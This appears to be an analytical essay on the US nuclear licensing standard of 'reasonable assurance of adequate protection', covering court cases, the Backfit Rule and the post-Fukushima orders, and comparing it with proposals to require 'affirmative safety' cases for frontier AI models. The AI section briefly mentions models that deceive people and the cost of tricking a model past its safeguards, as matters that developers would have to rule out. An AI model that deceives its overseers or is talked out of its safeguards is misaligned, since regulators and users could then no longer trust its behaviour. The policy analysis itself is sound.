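# The nuclear standard of "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" as a benchmark for AI safety cases

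## What the nuclear standard says and how much confidence it demands

"Reasonable assurance of adequate protection" is the test that a civilian nuclear reactor must pass before it may operate in the United States. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has applied it since 1975, and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) applied it before then. For more than sixty years, these agencies and the courts have argued over how sure a regulator must be that a reactor is safe when the possible accidents are rare, severe and hard to test for in advance. Regulators of artificial intelligence face a similar problem when the developer of a frontier AI model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, argues that the model is safe. They must decide how sure they need to be before accepting the argument.

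Developers increasingly present such arguments as safety cases. A safety case is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The author states a top claim, breaks it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. US reactor applicants instead file a safety analysis report, which describes the plant, the limits it must stay within and its calculated behaviour in accidents. NRC staff then check that report against detailed regulations.

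### Level and confidence

The nuclear standard combines wording from a statute and a regulation. Under section 182(a) of the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, the Commission must be able to find, before licensing a reactor, that its operation "will provide adequate protection to the health and safety of the public". The Commission's own rule on operating licences, 10 CFR 50.57(a)(3), has long required it to find "reasonable assurance" that the licensed activities "can be conducted without endangering the health and safety of the public" and that the operator will comply with the regulations.

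Adequate protection is a level of safety, and reasonable assurance is a degree of confidence that the plant reaches that level. If a bridge must carry forty tonnes, that requirement sets the level, and the number of load tests an inspector wants to see depends on the confidence required. A regulator can change either one without changing the other, but people who ask whether the nuclear standard is "strict" often confuse the two.

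Congress did not define "adequate protection" numerically. It wanted both to protect the public and to encourage a new industry, so the standard must require more than "some safety" but cannot demand zero risk. The NRC may not consider cost when it sets the required level, and the numerical safety goals it adopted in 1986 are policy targets, not the licensing test. "Reasonable assurance" has no numerical definition either, though opponents of reactors have tried more than once to give it one.

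The applicant carries the burden of proof. In a contested hearing, it must demonstrate reasonable assurance by a preponderance of the evidence, the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". An opponent who wants the licence refused for a particular reason must first present enough evidence on that point to make a case that would stand if unanswered. The applicant must then answer it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Memorandum and Order* of 1 April 2009 on the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey restated this sequence from older rulings, and the sequence mattered a good deal in that case.

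Most of the argument in a licensing case is about the regulations rather than the statute. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board's *Initial Decision* (2007) on the same plant described compliance with the regulations as a "touchstone" for reasonable assurance. The Board is a panel of three administrative judges that hears disputes before the commissioners do. The Commission writes its rules to spell out, component by component, what adequate protection requires, so a plant that meets the rules normally provides adequate protection. A party to a licensing hearing may not challenge the rules themselves. Anyone who thinks a rule is too weak has to ask the Commission to change it for everyone.

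### A provisional finding, then a definitive one

A regulator also has to decide when it must be sure, a question the Supreme Court took up in 1961. In 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company had received a provisional permit to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes more fuel than it burns, on the shore of Lake Erie about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. Several unions intervened and, according to the law review note *Atomic Energy Law*, claimed that the reactor would jeopardise their members' health, safety and property. After long hearings the AEC kept the permit in force. It found reasonable assurance that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that site without undue risk, but made no such finding about the finished reactor. Before operating it, the company would have to show in a final hazards report that the actual design was safe.

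A court of appeals set the permit aside, but the U.S. Supreme Court reversed in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). In an opinion by Justice Brennan, the Court held that Congress had contemplated a step-by-step procedure in which an applicant gets a construction permit, builds the reactor, and then applies separately to operate it. A provisional finding about the general type of reactor and its location was enough for the construction permit. Before allowing operation, the AEC would have to make a definitive finding that it would provide adequate protection. The Court declined to demand "compelling reasons" for building near a large city, and it would not assume that the AEC would exceed its powers when deciding whether to allow operation.

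Justice Douglas, dissenting in *Power Reactor Development Co.* with Justice Black, read the same sections as requiring a safety finding before construction. The Act requires that finding only in section 182, which covers licence applications, and section 185 treats a construction permit as a licence without setting a safety test of its own. The timing matters in practice because once the plant is finished and conforms to the Act, section 185 directs the Commission to issue the licence unless someone shows good cause against it, and by then the owner has already spent the money to build the plant.

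The majority's scheme lets confidence grow with the evidence, which seems sensible for a new technology. The public bears little risk between the provisional finding and the definitive one, because a half-built reactor holds no fuel and cannot melt down. The scheme relies on this physical fact, though the legal argument mostly takes it for granted.

### Emergency cooling and the word "assure"

In the 1970s the dispute moved from when the finding should be made to how strong it had to be. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, emergency pumps have to refill the vessel before the metal cladding around the fuel overheats, turns brittle and shatters. In 1971 the AEC adopted General Design Criterion 35, which called for "abundant emergency core cooling". A few weeks after it took effect, the agency issued interim criteria with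 numerical limits. Calculations had to show that in such an accident the cladding would get no hotter than 2,300°F and no more than 1 per cent of it would react with water or steam. The core also had to keep a shape that water could cool, and the system had to keep removing heat for an extended period.

All of this rested on calculation. No commercial reactor had been through a large loss-of-coolant accident, and engineers disagreed about how well the models described one. That November the AEC opened a rulemaking to examine its interim criteria, and some witnesses criticised them and urged stricter ones.

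After an unsuccessful lawsuit, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and his fellow petitioners asked the AEC to shut the reactors down. They argued that the design criterion called for features to "assure" that the cooling system would work, and that nobody could assure this because the experts were divided.

The AEC rejected the premise. It answered, "We cannot — and do not — claim 'assurance' as an absolute", and described the petitioners' standard as an impossible 100 per cent. It relied partly on the rulemaking record, which included months of hearings and more than 22,000 pages of transcript. By the agency's account, expert opinion in that record ranged from people who found the interim criteria too conservative to a few who had reservations about some aspect of them. It noted that none of the petitioners' own experts supported a shutdown. It also relied on defence in depth, in which emergency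 cooling was only one layer: conservative design and quality control come first, then devices that detect and contain abnormal conditions, then backup systems.

Robinson (1975), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Nader v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, upheld the refusal. He called reasonable assurance the "hallmark" of many of the agency's safety regulations, including the operating-licence rule. He reasoned that the general design criteria were engineering goals and the interim criteria were the working test of whether a plant met them. He also thought the petitioners' position would discourage the agency from reviewing its rules. If it had to close plants whenever a witness criticised the rules, it could never hold a hearing on improving them without putting its own past performance in question.

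That last argument is good, but less decisive than it first appears. At the end of 1973, months after refusing the shutdown, the AEC finished its rulemaking and lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F. It had therefore found reasonable assurance under a limit it was about to tighten. A critic can fairly say that the assurance was weaker than it sounded. The agency's defenders can reply that a standard that forbade operation whenever a better rule was in sight would never allow a plant to operate. The court found that the agency had support in the record for believing the cooling would work, but did not decide whether it would.

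### Oyster Creek and the 95% argument

The petitioners in the cooling case had asked for certainty, which made their request easy to refuse. The opponents of Oyster Creek made a more modest request for a numerical level of confidence.

The plant had run since 1969, and its owner, AmerGen, wanted to renew its licence for twenty more years. A steel shell about 100 feet tall surrounds the reactor and is meant to hold in radioactive material if a cooling pipe breaks. In the late 1980s an earlier owner discovered that water had been leaking down the outside of the shell during refuelling and soaking into a bed of sand around its base. The wet sand had corroded the steel. Workers removed the sand, cleaned the metal and coated it with epoxy. For the renewal, AmerGen promised to measure the shell's thickness by ultrasound every four years. Six citizens' groups said this was not often enough.

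The hearing was the first on any licence renewal, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted when it announced the result. The legal question was whether there was reasonable assurance that the ageing shell would keep meeting the plant's existing safety requirements, which is narrower than the question at first licensing. Technicians had taken over a thousand readings to find the thinnest areas, then set up nineteen fixed grids on the inner wall and measured them repeatedly between 1992 and 2006. The average thicknesses barely changed. The table shows the figures that mattered, and its last row is the opponents' corrosion rate multiplied over four years.

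| Quantity | Inches |
|---|---|
| Thickness in the original design | 1.154 |
| Thinnest grid average, 1992–2006 | 0.800 |
| Average thickness required | 0.736 |
| Margin at the top of the sand region | 0.064 |
| Margin at the bottom, where new water would drain | 0.229 |
| Loss in four years at the Board's maximum rate (0.0035 a year) | 0.014 |
| Loss in four years at the opponents' rate (0.039 a year) | 0.156 |

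The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board thought further corrosion unlikely because the sand was gone and the epoxy was sound. If corrosion did occur, the expected loss between inspections was 0.014 inch, well below the margin of 0.064 inch. The Board added that measurements every four years would be adequate even at the opponents' corrosion rate, which it called enormously conservative. But four years at that rate would remove 0.156 inch, which is within the margin at the bottom of the region but not at the top. Whether four-year intervals would be adequate at that rate therefore depends largely on where water would collect and how long it would stay.

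The opponents argued that reasonable assurance, applied to measurements like these, legally meant a 95% confidence level. An average of 49 ultrasound readings is an estimate, because the readings vary. Under a 95% test, an engineer would compare 0.736 inch with the lower end of a range around the measured average, not with the average itself. The range is calculated by a method that captures the true average 95% of the time. Noisier readings widen the range, which lowers that end and reduces the margin.

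The Board dismissed this argument in a footnote because it found no support for it in regulations or case law. On appeal, the opponents added that AmerGen and the staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had treated 95% as the requirement. The Commission replied that both had testified that no rule, engineering code or industry practice called for it. It held that reasonable assurance does not translate into 95% confidence or any other percentage, but rests on "sound technical judgment of the particulars of a case" and on compliance with the regulations.

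The opponents also argued that the Board had confused the two halves of the standard. In their view, it had asked whether the shell *probably* met the thickness criteria, when it should have asked whether the evidence showed *reasonable assurance* that the shell met them. If "probably" is enough, a regulator could in principle license a plant on 51% confidence. The Commission's reply does little to exclude this, since it describes AmerGen's task as showing compliance by a preponderance of the evidence.

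The result is less lax than that sounds because the criteria are already conservative. The 0.736-inch figure came from an analysis in which the shell can bear twice the stress of a postulated accident that combines an earthquake with a flooded refuelling cavity. The 0.064-inch margin was calculated as though the whole region were as thin as the worst six-inch square. Even a finding that the shell only probably meets such criteria therefore implies a much higher probability that it is safe, though nobody calculated how much higher.

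The opponents also could not challenge the criteria themselves, so the hearing tested only confidence that the shell met them. A study by Sandia National Laboratories had used a less favourable engineering assumption than the original analysis, and from it the opponents derived a required average thickness of about 0.844 inch, above the thinnest grid average on record. The Board refused to consider this argument because the assumption was not new information and the opponents had raised it too late. Sandia itself estimated that the shell in its existing condition still exceeded the required safety factor of two.

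The evidence on confidence was also lopsided. AmerGen presented fifteen witnesses and the NRC staff presented five. The citizens' groups presented one, a corrosion consultant who conceded that he was not a structural engineer. He showed that a trough for catching leaks had deteriorated before, but the Commission answered that this was not evidence that it would deteriorate again, so AmerGen had nothing to rebut.

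### The same record, two conclusions

The Board's confidence was tested during refuelling in late 2008, after the hearing but before the commissioners ruled. A protective coating peeled, and water got into four of the ten bays around the shell. Inspectors found a broken blister in epoxy that AmerGen's side had described at the hearing as pristine. Someone had left a drain valve closed, and two of the five tubes for detecting leaks lay disconnected on the floor. According to Commissioner Gregory Jaczko, workers noticed the water only by chance.

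The metal loss under the blister was about 0.003 inch. The majority concluded from this that the layers of inspection had caught a minor problem and that the safety finding stood. Jaczko agreed that the plant should have its licence but dissented on the inspection schedule. He argued that the Board had trusted a set of promises, several of which the operator had just failed to carry out. He would have moved the next full inspection from 2012 to 2010, which he thought would have given the Commission "the reasonable assurance it needs". The majority, reading the same inspection report, believed that the Commission already had it. Later that year, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2009) restated in a letter its conclusion that the shell met the engineering code.

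The citizens' groups went to court. Relying partly on the 1961 Supreme Court case, they argued that the NRC owed the public a definitive finding but had hedged by endorsing the Board's conclusion "subject to" some further discussion. The Third Circuit disagreed and denied the petition in *New Jersey Environmental Federation v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2011). It said the phrase qualified the NRC's refusal to review the Board's decision, not the safety finding. The court had also asked the parties whether the Fukushima accident, two months before the ruling, changed anything, and it concluded that it did not. The judges deferred to the NRC on technical matters and saw their task as checking that there was substantial evidence, not weighing it. They never discussed the 95% argument, so the ruling leaves the Commission's answer in place without endorsing it.

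Nobody can infer a probability from these decisions, because the people who made them were not estimating one. They set a criterion, assembled a record, heard objections and gave reasons, and a court checked that the reasons had support. This method has an advantage when no credible probability exists, as with emergency cooling in 1973. But when two commissioners draw different conclusions from the same record, no calculation shows which of them is wrong, and a reviewing court will not try to decide. The method also needs something definite to be confident about, such as the 0.736 inch of steel that both sides could argue over at Oyster Creek.

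## The Backfit Rule: when cost may count against safety

The dispute at Oyster Creek was over whether an old plant met criteria that engineers had set long before. Sometimes an accident or a better calculation reveals a new hazard, and the criteria themselves start to look too weak. Builders of new plants can follow a stricter rule, but the owner of a running plant has to buy equipment, alter finished structures and perhaps lose weeks of electricity sales, and will ask whether the improvement is worth the money. The same question would arise over new safeguards for an AI model already in public use. A backfit is nuclear lawyers' term for a new or changed requirement for a plant that already has its licence or permit. The Backfit Rule, 10 CFR 50.109, governs when the NRC may order one and when it may consider the cost.

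### Criticism from both sides

The AEC wrote the first version of the Backfit Rule in 1970, explaining that rapid changes in technology kept producing new safety features. Under the rule, the agency could order a backfit that would provide "substantial, additional protection which is required for the public health and safety". Owners apparently always had to fix a plant that had fallen out of compliance with its licence or the agency's rules.

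By the end of the 1970s the rule had critics on both sides, as Judge Abner Mikva recounted in the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987). The presidential commission on the 1979 Three Mile Island accident complained that the rule had never required the NRC to consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. In 1985 the chairman of an NRC task force complained that past backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars and might in some cases have made plants less safe. Both complaints could be true, because an agency without a settled test can order many unnecessary changes while missing important ones.

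In 1985, the NRC adopted a cost-benefit test. It would order a backfit only if an analysis showed that it would substantially increase overall protection and that the increase justified the direct and indirect costs. Staff had to consider nine factors, including the change in public risk, the cost of downtime and the burden on the NRC. The GAO, Congress's auditor, had wanted a documented analysis for every backfit and thought the new rule and related management changes provided for this.

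The test did not apply to backfits that restored compliance or ensured "no undue risk", the NRC's other name for adequate protection. But in its commentary on the rule, the NRC excluded "new or modified interpretations" of undue risk from this exemption. It told the court in its brief that cost would never excuse an owner from meeting the existing standard, but that the Commission would consider whether the benefits justified the cost to owners before tightening it. Suppose geologists found that earthquakes near some plants could be stronger than designers had assumed. Owners would still have to meet the old earthquake standard whatever the cost, but the NRC could decide against a stricter one because stronger supports would cost too much.

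### The court's two tiers

The advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists sued, arguing that the Atomic Energy Act never allows the NRC to consider cost when it decides on backfits. The D.C. Circuit thought this argument went too far but struck down the rule anyway.

Section 182(a) of the Act requires adequate protection and does not mention cost. Congress had written a cost-benefit test into a flood-control law in 1936, so it knew how to require one. Mikva also found nothing in the Act's history suggesting that cost should count. When a senator asked in 1974 whether the AEC ever let cost stand in the way of the newest safety devices, its director of regulation replied that the safety decision came first: "If it costs additional money, it costs additional money." The Supreme Court's 1961 decision on the reactor near Detroit also supported excluding cost, though Mikva conceded that its holding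 was narrower and concerned money already spent on construction.

He also relied on the agency's earlier position in the *Maine Yankee* case of 1973, in which opponents had asked it to weigh a plant's risks against its benefits. The agency refused, reasoning that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed", and no more dangerous because the public could do without it. By this reasoning, a regional shortage or surplus of electricity has no bearing on whether a plant's risk is acceptable, so neither owners nor opponents can rely on it.

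The court derived two tiers of regulation from this. Under section 182(a), the NRC must decide what adequate protection requires and impose it on every plant, without considering cost at either step. Section 161 separately lets the NRC set standards to protect health or "minimize danger to life or property". Since section 182(a) already compels adequate protection, section 161 must authorise something more. The NRC need not use that extra power, so it may consider cost when deciding whether to do so. The court struck down the 1985 rule because the NRC's account of it let cost influence what counted as adequate protection. Mikva called the rule "an exemplar of ambiguity and vagueness" and suspected that the NRC had made it vague on purpose.

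Judge Stephen Williams agreed that cost could count in the second tier, and he gave a good reason. A safety device might be cheap to build into a new reactor but ruinously expensive to add to an old one. If cost could never count, the NRC would have to either require the device everywhere, perhaps closing older plants over a modest gain in safety, or require it nowhere, even though new plants could easily include it.

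He refused to join the majority's discussion of section 182(a). The NRC was not claiming that it could consider cost under that section, so he saw no need to rule on the question, and he thought a flat ban on considering cost could be dangerous. In a severe energy shortage, an expensive safety measure might save a few lives while the loss of nuclear power caused many more deaths through economic disruption. He thought the NRC should then weigh such harms when deciding what protection was "adequate".

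This is a serious objection to *Maine Yankee*. Needing a plant's electricity doesn't make the plant safer, but people may still be safer with it than without it. Congress could amend the Act in such an emergency, as Williams acknowledged. The NRC could also decide that adequate protection did not require the measure, but the majority had forbidden it to decide this because the measure was expensive.

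### The 1988 rule and the missing criteria

The NRC issued a revised rule in June 1988. It kept most of the old structure but stated that cost would play no part in "defining, redefining, or enforcing" adequate protection. In practice, the NRC has to work through these questions:

1. Is it imposing a new or changed requirement on a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation? If it is only asking for information or suggesting a voluntary step, the rule does not apply.
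2. Does the plant need the change to comply with its licence, NRC rules or orders, or its owner's written commitments? If so, the cost-benefit test does not apply.
3. Is the change necessary to ensure that the plant provides adequate protection? If so, the NRC must order it whatever it costs.
4. Is the NRC defining or redefining the level of protection that counts as adequate? Again, the cost-benefit test does not apply.
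5. If none of the exceptions in steps 2 to 4 applies, does an analysis show a substantial increase in overall protection that justifies the direct and indirect costs? Only then may the NRC order the change.

Anyone who invokes an exception must still document the purpose of the backfit, the reasons for it and the basis for the exception, as *Backfitting Guidelines* (Allison, Conran and Trottier, 1990) explains to NRC staff and plant owners.

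The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again, objecting that the rule contained no objective criteria for separating measures necessary for adequate protection from those that go beyond it. Without such criteria, a commissioner who thought a measure was too expensive could conclude that it went beyond adequate protection. The measure would then be subject to the cost-benefit test and fail it, and no one would have to state that cost had influenced what counted as adequate protection.

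The D.C. Circuit upheld the rule in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989), with Mikva again writing for the court. The court held that neither the Act nor the 1987 decision required the NRC to write criteria for adequate protection. Most backfit decisions would depend on whether a plant complied with the existing regulations, which normally settles the question of adequate protection. For the rest, the court accepted case-by-case technical judgement. It quoted the NRC's statement that a generally applicable definition "does not exist, and cannot exist, at least not yet", and noted that the challengers themselves called adequate protection an evolving standard. If the NRC later misapplied the rule, the challengers could contest that decision then.

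The court's reasoning is legally persuasive, but it only partly meets the worry. The point about compliance is the strongest because it removes many routine disputes, but it helps least with new hazards that the regulations do not cover, where a regulator is most likely to be tempted to consider cost. The challengers' concession also proves less than the court suggested, since a standard can evolve and still have written criteria at any given time. Anyone who sued later would need evidence that cost had driven a decision written up as engineering judgement, and judges usually defer to such judgement.

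The procedure adds to the difficulty because, under the staff manual, an owner can appeal a finding that adequate protection requires a backfit, but members of the public have no matching right. They can still petition the NRC to order a backfit, and can take part if the proposal becomes a rulemaking or a licence amendment. The court held that the manual was not reviewable because it contained only internal guidelines.

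The missing criteria also create the opposite temptation, because staff who cannot show that a measure is worth its cost have a reason to call it necessary for adequate protection.

### The orders after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off all alternating-current power to five of the six reactors at Fukushima Dai-ichi in Japan. Operators could no longer cool three of them, and the fuel was damaged. A year later the NRC issued three orders to American plants. The table gives the NRC's legal ground for each order, followed by two later measures.

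| Measure | Legal ground | Cost-benefit test? |
|---|---|---|
| Plans and equipment for a loss of power at a whole site (March 2012) | Necessary to ensure adequate protection | No |
| Reliable containment vents (March 2012) | Necessary to ensure adequate protection | No |
| Water-level instruments for spent fuel pools (March 2012) | Special exemption from the Backfit Rule | No |
| Vents that still work after core damage (June 2013) | Cost-justified substantial improvement | Yes |
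| Filters on the vents (proposed November 2012) | Staff argued for a cost-justified improvement; the NRC did not order them | Yes |

The first order, the NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Requirements for Mitigation Strategies* (2012), required owners to prepare for a disaster that struck every reactor on a site at once. They had to keep the fuel cool first with installed equipment, then with portable equipment stored at the plant, and finally with supplies from elsewhere. An order issued after the September 2001 attacks had assumed damage to only part of one unit.

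The NRC called these measures necessary for adequate protection. It also said that a similar accident was unlikely in the United States and that running the plants posed no imminent threat, and it gave the owners of operating plants until as late as the end of 2016 to finish the work. A critic could ask how plants could lack something necessary for nearly five years and still be safe enough to run. The order's wording suggests an answer, since the NRC wanted the measures so that it could "continue to have reasonable assurance". On this view, new information obliges owners to improve a plant by a deadline, but they may legally run it as it is until then. This approach is workable and resembles the AEC's 1973 decision to keep reactors running while it tightened the cooling limits, although it gives "necessary" a weaker meaning than most readers would expect.

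NRC staff had instead proposed that the Commission justify all three orders by *redefining* adequate protection, as the fourth step above allows. In *Commissioner Ostendorff's Comments on SECY-12-0025*, he objected that the mitigation and vent orders filled gaps that Fukushima had exposed in the existing level of protection, rather than "raising the bar", and so belonged under the third step. Owners would pay the same either way, but he thought a change in the minimum level itself belonged in a rulemaking, with comments from the public and the NRC's expert advisers. The final orders followed his approach.

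Ostendorff did not think the pool instruments were needed for adequate protection. At Fukushima, nobody could tell how much water remained in the pools of used fuel, and responders diverted helicopters and water cannon to refill them. Later analysis found that the water in the pool causing most concern had never fallen below the top of the fuel. Better instruments would have prevented confusion, but he saw no evidence that their absence had caused a release of radiation. Staff also had not shown that the instruments would justify their cost.

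With no way left to satisfy the Backfit Rule, the NRC exempted the instrument order from it. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Spent Fuel Pool Instrumentation* (2012) acknowledged that there was not enough information for a full backfit analysis and described the exemption as a "highly exceptional action". Ostendorff counted only one earlier official use of this exemption, for a 2009 rule on aircraft impacts. The exemption probably produced a sensible result, but it also means that the rule constrains the Commission somewhat less than the list of steps suggests. The NRC's *Mitigation of Beyond-Design-Basis Events* (2019) later turned both the mitigation order and the instrument order into general regulations.

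The hardest argument was over vents. The Mark I containment, used at Fukushima and at some American boiling-water reactors, is a small structure around the reactor that can fail if pressure builds up inside. Opening a vent releases the pressure and makes it easier to pump in water. At Fukushima the operators struggled to open the vents without power, and the delay contributed to core damage and hydrogen explosions. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard To Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2012) required dependable vents at plants with this containment or the slightly larger Mark II, again as necessary for adequate protection. The NRC put off deciding whether to require filters, which would trap radioactive material when operators opened a vent after the core had melted.

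Later in 2012 the NRC staff recommended filters as a "cost-justified substantial safety enhancement". Because the staff had placed filters in the second tier, the filters had to be worth their cost. In the argument for filters quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Hearing on Filtered Containment Vents*, the measurable benefits alone would not exceed the costs, so the argument also relied on qualitative factors, such as the value of a strong containment as a layer of defence. Power Magazine reported an NRC estimate of up to $15 million for filtered vents and other estimates of $30 million or more.

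In March 2013 the Commission declined to order filters and left the matter to a future rulemaking. *NRC commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear, reports that only Chairwoman Allison Macfarlane supported the staff. The group called the result a denial of public safety to save the industry money. NRC staff later found that filters could reduce the harm from an accident but would not meet the numerical threshold for a substantial improvement. The estimated risk to individuals was already below the health objectives in the NRC's safety goals, so the goals limited how much further improvement the NRC could justify by numbers.

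The Commission did require vents that would keep working after core damage. The NRC's *Order Modifying Licenses With Regard to Reliable Hardened Containment Vents* (2013) therefore justified the requirements for a single vent on two legal grounds. The vent had to help prevent core damage because the NRC considered this necessary for adequate protection. Making it also work after core damage, in extreme heat and radiation, counted as an improvement that had to justify its cost, and the NRC found that it did, partly because of qualitative factors much like those offered for filters.

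The distinction between preventing a meltdown and coping with one is clear, but the order offers no general test that explains why the first tier stops there. The NRC's account of adequate protection includes features that limit releases after an accident. If the Commission had treated filters as one of those features, their price would have been irrelevant. The orders do not show that price influenced the classification, though a reader could not easily tell if it had. The first recommendation of the NRC's Fukushima task force had been a "logical, systematic, and coherent" framework for adequate protection, twenty-two years after the court ruled that the agency did not need objective criteria.

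### The rewrite of 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to set "stringent thresholds" for when it may demand design changes after construction has begun. The NRC responded in July 2026 with a proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, which would put these thresholds in Parts 52 and 53 of its regulations, for plants that use a certified design or a manufacturing licence. The proposal's list of major provisions does not include the Backfit Rule. Whatever thresholds the NRC adopts, it must still order any change that adequate protection requires, because that duty comes from the Act.

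The executive order also called for "determinate and data-backed thresholds" to keep safety assessments focused on "credible, realistic risks". The Union of Concerned Scientists had asked for objective criteria in 1989 to keep cost from weakening safety requirements, whereas the president wanted firmer criteria to narrow the risks that regulators examine. The NRC proposed thresholds to separate accidents that a plant's design must handle from those beyond its design basis, with different methods of assessment for each. These thresholds would make decisions more predictable, but they would not determine how much protection is adequate, and the accidents that prompted the 2012 orders were beyond the design basis.

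The proposal comes closest to the *Maine Yankee* question in its rules on where reactors may be built. The NRC would keep its preference for sparsely populated sites but allow reactors in denser areas when an assessment of "societal risks and societal benefits" justified it. If every such reactor must separately provide adequate protection, the NRC would use the comparison only to decide when to relax an extra precaution, as the second tier allows. But if the benefits could make up for a shortfall in protection, the NRC would be treating a plant as safer because people need it.

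The Backfit Rule generally does not apply when the NRC relaxes a requirement, as Allison and colleagues explained. To make an existing plant safer than adequate protection requires, the NRC must show a substantial benefit that justifies the cost. To withdraw a requirement, it usually does not have to show under that rule that the savings justify any loss of safety. The NRC estimated that its July proposal would save the agency and industry a net $1.86 billion before discounting.

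In October 2026 the NRC issued a final rule that concerns evidence more than cost. An applicant for a commercial licence may rely on an earlier authorisation of the same design by the Department of Energy or the Department of War to show that its safety features work. The applicant must identify how that authorisation satisfies NRC regulations and address any differences in the design, the site or the hazards. The executive order used stronger language, urging the NRC not to revisit risks that the authorising department had already addressed. The rule keeps the level of protection the same but lets the NRC base part of its confidence on another agency's review.

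Judges hearing a challenge to any of these changes would owe the NRC less deference than before. Under the Supreme Court's *Chevron* decision of 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. The two-tier reading should survive, since the D.C. Circuit found the Act so clear in 1987 that it did not need *Chevron*. Williams had thought the NRC might regard its cost-blind reading as only one of several lawful choices. If so, a later Commission could once have adopted another reading and asked for deference, but it would now have to persuade a court that the new reading was correct. Another appeals court, or the Supreme Court, would not be bound by the 1987 decision and could consider Williams's argument about an energy shortage.

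*Loper Bright* has less effect on technical decisions about what adequate protection requires at a particular plant. The D.C. Circuit's 1989 decision treated these as decisions Congress had left to the NRC's expertise, and courts may still respect discretion that a statute gives to an agency. The NRC therefore still has most of the say over whether a plant needs a particular pump, although judges decide whether the NRC may consider the pump's price.

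## Proposals to hold AI developers to a nuclear-style standard

Researchers and lawmakers have proposed several times that AI developers be required to show a model is safe before they train or release it, much as a reactor's owner must before running the plant. But nobody appears to have proposed the whole nuclear standard, under which a regulator must find reasonable assurance of adequate protection before it grants a licence. Researchers have mostly borrowed the NRC's risk figures, or the principle that the developer carries the burden of proof. California's legislators came closer to the wording in 2024, with a bill that required "reasonable assurance", though apparently without nuclear law in mind.

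### Affirmative safety

Researchers usually call the idea "affirmative safety", meaning that a developer must stop unless it can present evidence that the risk is acceptably low. Under the voluntary policies that AI companies began publishing in 2023, a developer tests a model for dangerous capabilities and generally carries on unless the tests find some. A developer with inconclusive test results could therefore proceed under those policies but not under affirmative safety.

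Miotti (2025), in *Taking control*, written in the run-up to Britain's AI Safety Summit of 2023, objected that the voluntary policies presume a model safe until auditors show otherwise. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, based a risk management scheme on the opposite presumption, that a model is unsafe until shown to be safe. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, applied the same presumption to a hypothetical US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to define where unacceptable risk begins in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.

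| Proposal | What the developer must show | To whom | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Extinction risk is acceptably low | A national or international regulator | No risk figure; the duty depends on computing power used in training |
| Wasil and colleagues | Each category of risk is below its limit | A regulator, which sets the limits | Illustrative: 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons or loss of control, 1 in 1,000 for economic shock |
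| Hastings-Woodhouse | A safety case at each checkpoint | The project's board, voting by supermajority | Left to the board |
| Raman and colleagues | The model stays within limits on dangerous capabilities | Regulators | For example, a rise of 25 percentage points in an attacker's chance of success is intolerable |

Miotti proposed letting companies train models only up to 10^24 computing operations, roughly the size of ChatGPT in 2023, and reserving anything larger for a new international consortium. The duty to show safety would begin at some lower level. A company might have to show that its model could not deceive people without being instructed to, or that tricking the model into ignoring its safeguards would cost more than $100,000. But Miotti conceded that AI experts did not know how to affirmatively show that a model was safe, so at the time the duty would have worked much like a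 ban.

Wasil and colleagues would accept evidence about a model's outputs, internal workings and development, and about the developer's security and emergency plans. A developer might have to prove that its tools can tell a deceptive model from an honest one when both behave identically. The risk limits are harder to interpret because the paper gives no period for them. If a limit of 1 in 100,000 applies to each model and the industry releases fifty models a year, the total allowed risk is about 1 in 2,000 a year. Raman and colleagues similarly note that a limit's strictness has to suit the period and the number of scenarios it covers.

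In Hastings-Woodhouse's scheme, the technical teams would go to the board before and after the main training run, before using a model internally, and before giving it access to more systems or data. She expected pauses, since developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can write a watertight safety case for them. She also borrowed the NRC's licensing requirement that a plant have emergency plans, but not the standard of confidence attached to it, which is "reasonable assurance" that people can and will take adequate protective measures in an emergency.

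Raman and colleagues at Berkeley come closest to addressing confidence. They would measure a model's danger partly through "uplift" studies, in which one group plans a fictitious attack using only the internet and another uses both the internet and the model. Experts then rate both sets of plans. This gives an estimate with a margin of error, so a developer can compare either the average increase or the upper end of the confidence interval with the limit. Raman and colleagues mention both options without choosing one, but add that an interval overlapping the limit should lead to a larger study.

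This resembles the dispute at Oyster Creek, where opponents wanted a 95% confidence level and the NRC refused to adopt any percentage. Medical-device regulators have been more willing to set a percentage. Raman and colleagues cite a Food and Drug Administration requirement for emergency injectors that combines a reliability figure with 95% confidence. They give the reliability as 99.99% and equate it with one failure in 100,000, but 99.99% means one in 10,000. For an AI regulator that wanted numbers for both safety and confidence, the FDA requirement would be a better model than the NRC's approach.

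### What the NRC's numbers measure

The NRC's 1986 safety goals compare the risk from a reactor with risks people already face. For an average person living close to a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For people in a wider area around the plant, the risk of fatal cancer from its operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

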